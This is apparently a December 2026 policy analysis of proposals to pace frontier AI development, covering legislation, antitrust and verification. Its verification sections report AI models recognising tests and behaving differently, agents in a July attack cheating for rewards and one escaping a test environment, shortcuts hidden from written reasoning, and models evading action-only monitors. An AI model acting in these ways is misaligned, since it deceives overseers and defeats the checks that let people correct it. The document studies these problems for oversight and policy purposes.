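A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic has committed to doing so. Amodei pointed out that if American companies take the second step and slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese developers will overtake them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei's view that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The second step could therefore gain at most about a year, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. To gain the rest, the United States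 would have to reach an agreement with China or lengthen its lead, which is one reason he also wants tighter controls on chip exports.

### What Amodei wants in law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (30 November 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. Parekh (2026) explains the law's five principles in more detail in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

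| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed testers look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders check safety practices from inside the company, as bank supervisors do |
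| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one |
| Pacing | An agency blocks models that reach a set level of capability without matching safety and security |

In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh points out that the powers to block training would be something close to a licence to train, which the government could withhold even when no disaster was imminent. Amodei still rejects a complete halt, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

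Anthropic has begun to apply some of these ideas to itself. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei calls this wait an experiment, and it is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to impose.

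### The bill Anthropic circulated

Amodei's November proposals were stricter than a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

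Six weeks later Amodei asked for licensed testers and broader powers to block models. He also wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passages on state law and lawsuits with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic may have changed its position under criticism, or the bill may have contained only what the company thought Congress would pass. A rewritten bill would help show which, because it would put the essay's proposals in a form legislators could vote on.

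### OpenAI's proposed limits

Also on 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

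Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without these details, their proposal is a call for a voluntary pledge, whereas Amodei wants an agency with the power to stop a training run. OpenAI did report taking one costly step itself, pausing the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment.

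### Champions outside the companies

Scientists such as Yoshua Bengio warned about catastrophic AI risk before most company leaders asked for a slowdown. These scientists are respected and have no AI product to protect, but they cannot make a company change its plans.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Mostafa Tolba also worked from within the United Nations when he pressed for the ozone treaty, but he had the US government's support.

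Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he will use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement. Google DeepMind's London headquarters gives Burnham some influence, but the company's parent and main competitors are American.

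Members of Congress could do more, but they disagree about the remedy. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Representative Sam Liccardo proposes that a federal centre define the industry's best safety practices, and that models meeting them be protected from liability under state law for the risk those practices address. The campaign group ARI wants states to keep full power to legislate until Congress puts a strong federal system into effect. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, though President Trump could veto it.

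Some campaigners do not regard the companies as allies. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

### Why competition law may stand in the way

AI companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition, because such agreements usually harm customers. Suppose several companies that each train four new models a year agree to train only two each. They would halve their training costs, and customers who wanted something better couldn't find it elsewhere, so they would keep paying for existing models. Even if the companies made the agreement for safety, they would benefit from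 it as a cartel would.

Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful in an industry should ask Congress for an exemption. A court might accept a narrow agreement on safety standards, but an agreement to hold back better products would be legally riskier.

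Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also mentioned antitrust problems. Antitrust law does not stop companies from jointly asking for regulation, which helps explain why the signers addressed the government. It also leaves each company free to slow down on its own. It is therefore a more serious obstacle to OpenAI's proposal, which depends on companies agreeing with one another, than to Amodei's, in which an agency would set the limits. CFC makers never had to agree on how much to produce, because the Montreal Protocol set the limits.

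### How the AI companies differ from DuPont

DuPont also made a dangerous product and came to support limits on it. But CFCs were a small part of its business, and it had replacements to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI and have nothing to sell in its place. Limits on AI would appear to cost them much more, so their support might seem better evidence of sincerity than DuPont's.

A limit on AI development could extend or erase the leading company's advantage, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the rivals need six months to reach the point where the leader is now, so its lead lasts longer. If a rule forbids anyone to go beyond that point, the rivals catch up in three months and the lead disappears. Amodei's thresholds fall between these cases, because a company could keep advancing if its safety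 work kept pace. This would favour companies that are good at safety, as Anthropic believes it is.

DuPont also went further than the AI companies have by announcing that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Altman and Amodei have endorsed limits and accepted short delays, but neither has announced that his company will stop making more capable models. In its safety policies, OpenAI has pledged to pause development at a "critical" level of risk, but only until it can build better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the July attack may have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it did.

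### Concern, fear of harsher rules or profit?

There is good evidence that some of the concern is sincere. Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, before he had an AI business to protect. Shortly before his September essay, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned to warn that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. People who give up a job to criticise their employer have little commercial reason to exaggerate.

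The timing also suggests that the four leaders wanted to avoid harsher rules. They spoke 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were urging the House speaker to keep them in session to act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose.

Others suspect a commercial motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doesn't deny that Amodei may be genuinely worried, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

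These motives can coexist, and all of them predict public support for pacing. They predict different behaviour in other situations.

| Situation | Sincere concern | Avoiding harsher rules | Commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress loses interest in AI | Keeps asking for binding limits | Stops asking | Asks only for rules that hurt rivals |
| A proposed rule would cost the company its lead | Accepts it if it reduces the danger | Accepts it only if the alternative is worse | Opposes it |
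| The company lobbies in private | Asks for what it supports in public | Asks for something weaker | Asks for rules that rivals will find harder to meet |
| No rule arrives | Slows down at its own expense | Does enough to look responsible | Carries on |

Musk does badly by this standard. In May he called Trump as part of a campaign that persuaded the president not to sign an executive order on AI, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar call. Musk may have changed his mind after the July attack, but he gave up nothing by writing that Amodei was right.

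The record of the other companies is mixed. Anthropic's confidential bill was weaker than its leader's later public position, which is consistent with a wish to limit regulation, but the delay to its next model suggests otherwise. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but has given no figure that outsiders could check.

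Most likely, concern led Amodei and many of the employees to speak, while politics and competition influenced when the companies acted and which rules they favoured. The situation in the table's first row has not arisen yet. The Democrats' victory made new AI laws more likely, so a company that only wanted to avoid harsher rules would still have reason to support milder ones.

### The case against a slowdown

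Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within two days, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then called the risks a hoax and himself a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). The July attack makes the hoax claim hard to defend, and a president cannot personally supervise tens of thousands of agents.

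His stronger argument, reported in CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026), is that the United States must keep its lead over China. People who fear AI can accept this argument too. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that if only the United States paused, the danger might come from Chinese models instead. Amodei's plan partly answers this, but its third step depends on the Chinese government, which has not agreed to it.

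Vice President JD Vance raised a different objection in Paris in February 2025. He suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Economists call this regulatory capture. If new rules cost every company $50 million a year, that would equal 0.5% of a large company's $10 billion computing budget but a quarter of a start-up's $200 million total budget. Amodei's proposed law would weaken the objection by exempting companies well behind the frontier, but a start-up would still face the rules as soon as it threatened the leaders.

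David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, has made the same accusation since at least October 2025, when *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) described his dispute with Anthropic. In September he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. His challenge is a fair test of sincerity, but a company that believes in the danger could still refuse, because slowing down alone might do little to reduce it.

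Sacks also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their long queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Still, if an agency had too few experts to judge a model quickly, patients and businesses would wait longer for useful products.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei in September. Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so a limit on computing power would reduce demand for its products. In July he had published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft, according to Internet Governance Project (2026). They argued that an open ecosystem is vital to American leadership. Open models let small companies build on AI without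 depending on a few suppliers, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

Many other people have money at stake. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market is tied to AI, and that a third of Americans' wealth depends on those shares. If the shares fell by 30 per cent, a tenth of the country's wealth would disappear, including part of many people's pensions. This is a good reason to announce limits early and phase them in, but a weaker reason to have none, since the shares could also fall after a serious accident or if AI earned less than investors expect.

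Trump has not opposed all action on AI. His administration suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks in the summer while the company complied with export controls. On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

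### Scoring the champion

As of December 2026, AI partly meets the condition of having a concentrated champion. Amodei, Altman and a few colleagues have the standing and resources to press for limits, but their companies also have strong reasons to keep advancing AI. Their opponents, who include the president and some of the richest people in the industry, have already stopped one executive order.

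The group has also had little time to show that it will persist. Tolba spent years on the ozone treaty, and Lindley Johnson worked on asteroid defence for decades. Most of the AI leaders have publicly supported pacing for less than six months. The score would rise if they kept pressing for a binding law even when it threatened their own lead, or if a government with authority over the companies took up the cause. The new Congress could do so, but its proposals would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to become law.

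## Can anyone check that AI is safe or that a limit is being kept?

Checking that a model is safe is different from checking that a company or country is keeping to an agreed limit. A company may honestly believe that its model is safe and be wrong, whereas a government may secretly break a treaty it fully understands. Some limits on AI would be much easier to check than safety.

### What safety tests can show

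In an evaluation, researchers give a model a task and record what it does. Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether the model can break into a practice computer, and others measure behaviour, such as whether it cheats when a task is impossible. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs both kinds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems in subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology.

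Evaluations are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. Breaking into a practice computer shows that a model has that ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different instruction.

Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true chance of failing each test is p, the chance of a perfect record is:

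(1 − p)^10,000

When p is 0.03 per cent, this comes to about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record even less likely, so the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 0.03 per cent. But that could still mean up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

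Most failures would do little harm, and other safeguards would stop some of the rest. A company can tolerate 300,000 wrong answers about train times, but not even a few cases in which the model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, reports that the most advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. If a model recognises 9,000 of 10,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 1,000 show how it would behave in ordinary use. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises to 0.3 per cent, or 3 million failures in a billion uses. If the model recognises all 10,000 tests, perfect results set no upper limit.

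Engineers testing for Y2K did not have this problem. When they set a computer's clock forward, its programs could not detect that the date was false, so a program that passed the test would probably work in 2000.

Astronomers also estimated how many asteroids they had missed by counting how often they saw ones already in their catalogue. AI testers could try something similar. If a second team searched independently and found almost only faults that the first team had listed, few others would seem to remain. But a model, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it is being observed, so both teams could miss the same faults.

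### Looking inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while it works, called activations. For example, they can record activations during honest and deceptive answers, then train a simple detector, called a probe, to distinguish the two. A probe might catch deception that can't be seen in the answer. But a probe trained on staged lies may miss real ones, and AISI warns that future models' internal patterns may be harder for people to interpret.

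A mathematical proof would avoid the problem of counting rare failures. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a proposal by the researchers Tegmark and Omohundro to extract the algorithms that a neural network has learned and prove that they meet a safety requirement. Such a proof could rule out certain harmful outputs, which testing cannot do, but it would cover only the harms that people had defined precisely.

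### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Wijk and colleagues learned from this text that the agents behind the July attack had recognised that the attack was unethical. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many authors include Yoshua Bengio, recommends checking such text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, because developers' choices could make the text less informative.

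*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

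Monitoring is also becoming harder even without such mistakes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow AISI to catch a misbehaving model, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. When researchers told models to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment, recent models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions.

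These experiments measured what models could do when instructed, not how often they would do it unprompted. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI's earlier report concluded that existing methods still largely work on today's systems, but that newer methods are not mature enough to replace them if they fail. Existing methods could fail if a model does all its reasoning in its activations and writes none of it down. Experts disagree about whether developers will adopt such designs.

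### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends on how a company supervises its models, which testing the model cannot reveal. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, can examine both the earlier stages of development and the company's supervision.

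In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's and compared them to bank examiners. Under Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists figures that evaluators would monitor, including how much AI research AI systems do and how the company divides its computing power.

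Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know where the gaps are, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence.

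OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations. The table combines details from their announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

| Organisation | Work at OpenAI | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control | They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently |
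| METR | Looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own checks missed during reinforcement learning | The first phase covers only one training run, the largest |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies models' internal workings to help monitor and correct training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

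Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

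The evaluators have some protection against pressure. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, controls its report's conclusions and can reveal which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what limited Apollo's work. But the ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness, because the July attack began during internal testing.

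Scientists could sample the air for CFCs without permission from the factories that made the chemicals. But evaluators embedded in an AI company need its consent for access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. A law such as the one Amodei proposes could give evaluators powers closer to those of bank examiners.

### Counting chips and electricity

A limit on computing power would avoid many of these difficulties, because inspectors would not have to predict how a model behaves. They could estimate the computing used in a training run from four quantities:

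total operations = chips × maximum operations per second × share of that maximum achieved × seconds

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 100 days. The run would take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a treaty capped each run at 10²⁶, the same site could break the limit in 29 days.

A site of this size is hard to hide. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, the site would draw 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. New sites also take time to build. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre, the largest kind, takes 12 months, although one company completed a frontier facility in around four.

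| What inspectors could count | Possible evidence | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Manufacturers' sales records and stock checks | Smuggled chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images and site visits | Many small sites |
| Electricity use | Power company records | What the chips are computing |
| Training runs | Computer logs and inspectors on site | Runs spread across several sites or recorded as other work |

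A company could divide a forbidden training run among ten data centres, each of which looked too small to break the limit. Inspectors would have to add up the work at all ten and show that it was all part of one training run. A data centre can also serve customers one week and train a model the next without looking any different from outside. A limit on how companies use models internally, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, would be even harder for outsiders to check because the model stays inside the company.

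Better algorithms are a deeper problem because they let a company improve its AI without breaking a limit on computing. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, the company can achieve twice as much under the same limit. Finke therefore expects AI to keep improving under a fixed cap. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that companies increasingly improve models by letting them reason for longer when answering a question, which a limit on pretraining would not restrict. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* concludes that computing is an increasingly unreliable guide to capability but still has advantages that many alternatives lack.

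### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed tracking progress more directly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity applies to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text before reinforcement learning begins.

To measure perplexity, researchers show the model text that was not in its training data. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss:

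loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

For this model, the loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. A model that predicts better has a lower loss.

Pachocki expects models with a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test to have further transformative abilities that nobody can yet specify. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a set level until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a new method to replace reading its written reasoning.

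A limit on perplexity would cover gains from better pretraining methods as well as from additional chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for models released since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken 11 months at the earlier rate but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, so companies would have little time to agree on a limit within that range. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way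 OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the sudden change. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text.

### Objections to a perplexity limit

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, such as not reflecting what models learn from reinforcement learning. The table uses Kaplan's figures for three OpenAI models.

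| Model | Loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also warns that limiting loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This could make AI less safe, because a model trained for rewards may learn to get them by cheating, as the agents in the July attack tried to do. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

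A company could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one unless they could inspect the company's data and training programs.

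Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their results. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. One divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, so their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. The second looks far more advanced only because its tokens are shorter. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could easily assemble a shared test.

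Larsen and colleagues worry more about improvements that companies discover but do not use while the limit is in force. If a company later broke the agreement, or someone stole its methods, capabilities could jump. They still favour the proposal because it would gain time and companies could add further limits. They respond similarly to Kaplan's first objection, saying that a limit that misses reinforcement learning is incomplete but can still help.

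OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Astronomers, by contrast, can compare NASA's asteroid catalogue with their own observations. Checking a perplexity limit would require evaluators with enough access to run the test themselves, and Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would judge the results.

### Could countries check one another?

Governments have accepted very intrusive inspections when they feared a weapon enough. Wasil and colleagues describe how START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed inspectors to watch certain sites around the clock and search every vehicle large enough to carry a restricted item. Both countries also agreed not to interfere with each other's monitoring, which relied mainly on satellites. Inspectors could use similar methods to track shipments of advanced chips. But counting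 chips would not be enough, because the same chip can do permitted or forbidden work.

Inspections also require the inspected country's continuing consent. In 2022, Russia stopped allowing inspections under a later nuclear treaty. Inspectors also may not know where to look. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed the violations afterwards. Employees of AI companies could be equally important sources, since they may know about a forbidden project that leaves little trace outside the company.

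Finke also describes proposals for enforcing a limit through AI treaties, in which countries would jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI data centres. Each country could then stop a violation by withholding its key. This would be a stronger threat than the ozone treaty's trade ban, but countries would have to trust the locking technology and accept that a rival could shut down their AI. Finke's own analysis assumes that no such system exists and that countries comply mainly to protect their reputations.

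A treaty would also need a way to decide when to relax the limit. A fixed date would be easy to check, but its arrival wouldn't show that AI had become safer. Progress in safety research would be a better reason to relax the limit, but governments might disagree about how much had been made. Finke recommends starting with a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for continuing safely. Governments could therefore begin a limit without being able to verify safety, but they would need some way to judge it before they could end the limit with confidence.

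Detecting violations quickly matters more for AI than it did for ozone. Scientists took about six years to report the illegal rise in CFC-11 emissions, but ozone loss is gradual, so countries still had time to correct it. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months. A violation that went unnoticed for even a year could therefore change which country leads, and fear of this could stop either from agreeing to a limit.

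### Why a limit might work without proof of safety

The case for optimism is that inspectors do not have to understand a model to restrict the computing that produces it. Frontier training needs a great deal of electricity and large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few manufacturers can make. CFC production was similarly concentrated in the 1980s, when five companies dominated the world supply. Governments did not have to predict exactly how much ozone a particular factory would destroy before restricting its output.

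Better algorithms would weaken such a limit, but it would still make progress much slower. Suppose that without a limit, the computing used for the largest training runs would quadruple every year, while better algorithms would double what each unit of computing achieves every year. Effective computing would then grow 64-fold in two years. If a treaty froze the computing used, effective computing would grow only fourfold over the same period.

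The benefit would shrink if AI made research on algorithms much faster, or if the limit led companies to put more effort into that research. The argument is therefore stronger for a slowdown of a year or two than for a permanent limit. Inspectors could also measure perplexity and test finished models, which would reveal some of the progress that counting chips would miss.

### Scoring the fix

As of December 2026, the two kinds of verification deserve separate scores.

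| What outsiders would check | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a frontier model is safe | Not met | They can find many dangers but cannot rule out rare or concealed ones that could cause a catastrophe |
| Whether a company or country is keeping to a limit on large-scale training | Partly met | They could count chips, sites and electricity, but could miss disguised training and better algorithms |

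The score for limits reflects what inspectors could reasonably expect to achieve, not an inspection system that exists. It would rise if a trial showed that inspectors could detect a deliberately hidden training run within weeks. The score for safety would rise if researchers had a method of checking safety that still worked on models that recognised when they were being tested, and if evaluators could publish enough evidence for others to check their conclusions.

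## Has the response to AI been weaker than the past successes?

AI has no cheap substitute, and nobody can fully verify that a frontier model is safe. The four conditions therefore predict a weaker response than the ozone layer, Y2K and asteroids eventually received. By December 2026, this prediction had largely held for rules and funding. Several governments required AI companies to assess and report dangers, but none had limited how capable a model may become. The prediction was less accurate about speed. Companies also held back some of their own models, which was not part of the prediction.

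### Laws that require care and disclosure

The strongest binding rule is the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", a term that covers dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or make it withdraw a model.

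In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act, some by 16 months. Those parts cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay matters little for catastrophic risk. A bigger weakness is that the Act mainly covers models that companies offer to customers in the EU, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's internal testing.

In the United States, Congress has passed no law on catastrophic AI risk, so states have acted first. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents, and summarize for the state the dangers they see in using models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's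 similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

These laws impose binding duties, with penalties, but the American ban on CFC sprays and the Montreal Protocol restricted the dangerous product itself. A company that obeys SB 53 can still train as powerful a model as it likes, and in Europe it can too unless the Commission intervenes.

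### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

International texts on AI have required even less. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but set no limits on them.

Governments then lost interest in safety. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) writes that the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show. Britain and the United States refused to sign its statement, and both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes that year. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, governments endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.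 The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI in his speech there.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, returned to the original subject. Its signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The signers were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so they have no obligations under the text.

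One treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, is legally binding, but it deals mainly with human rights and democracy. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline would require about as little of governments as the 1986 treaty on warning neighbours of nuclear accidents did. It could limit the damage from an incident but would not make one less likely.

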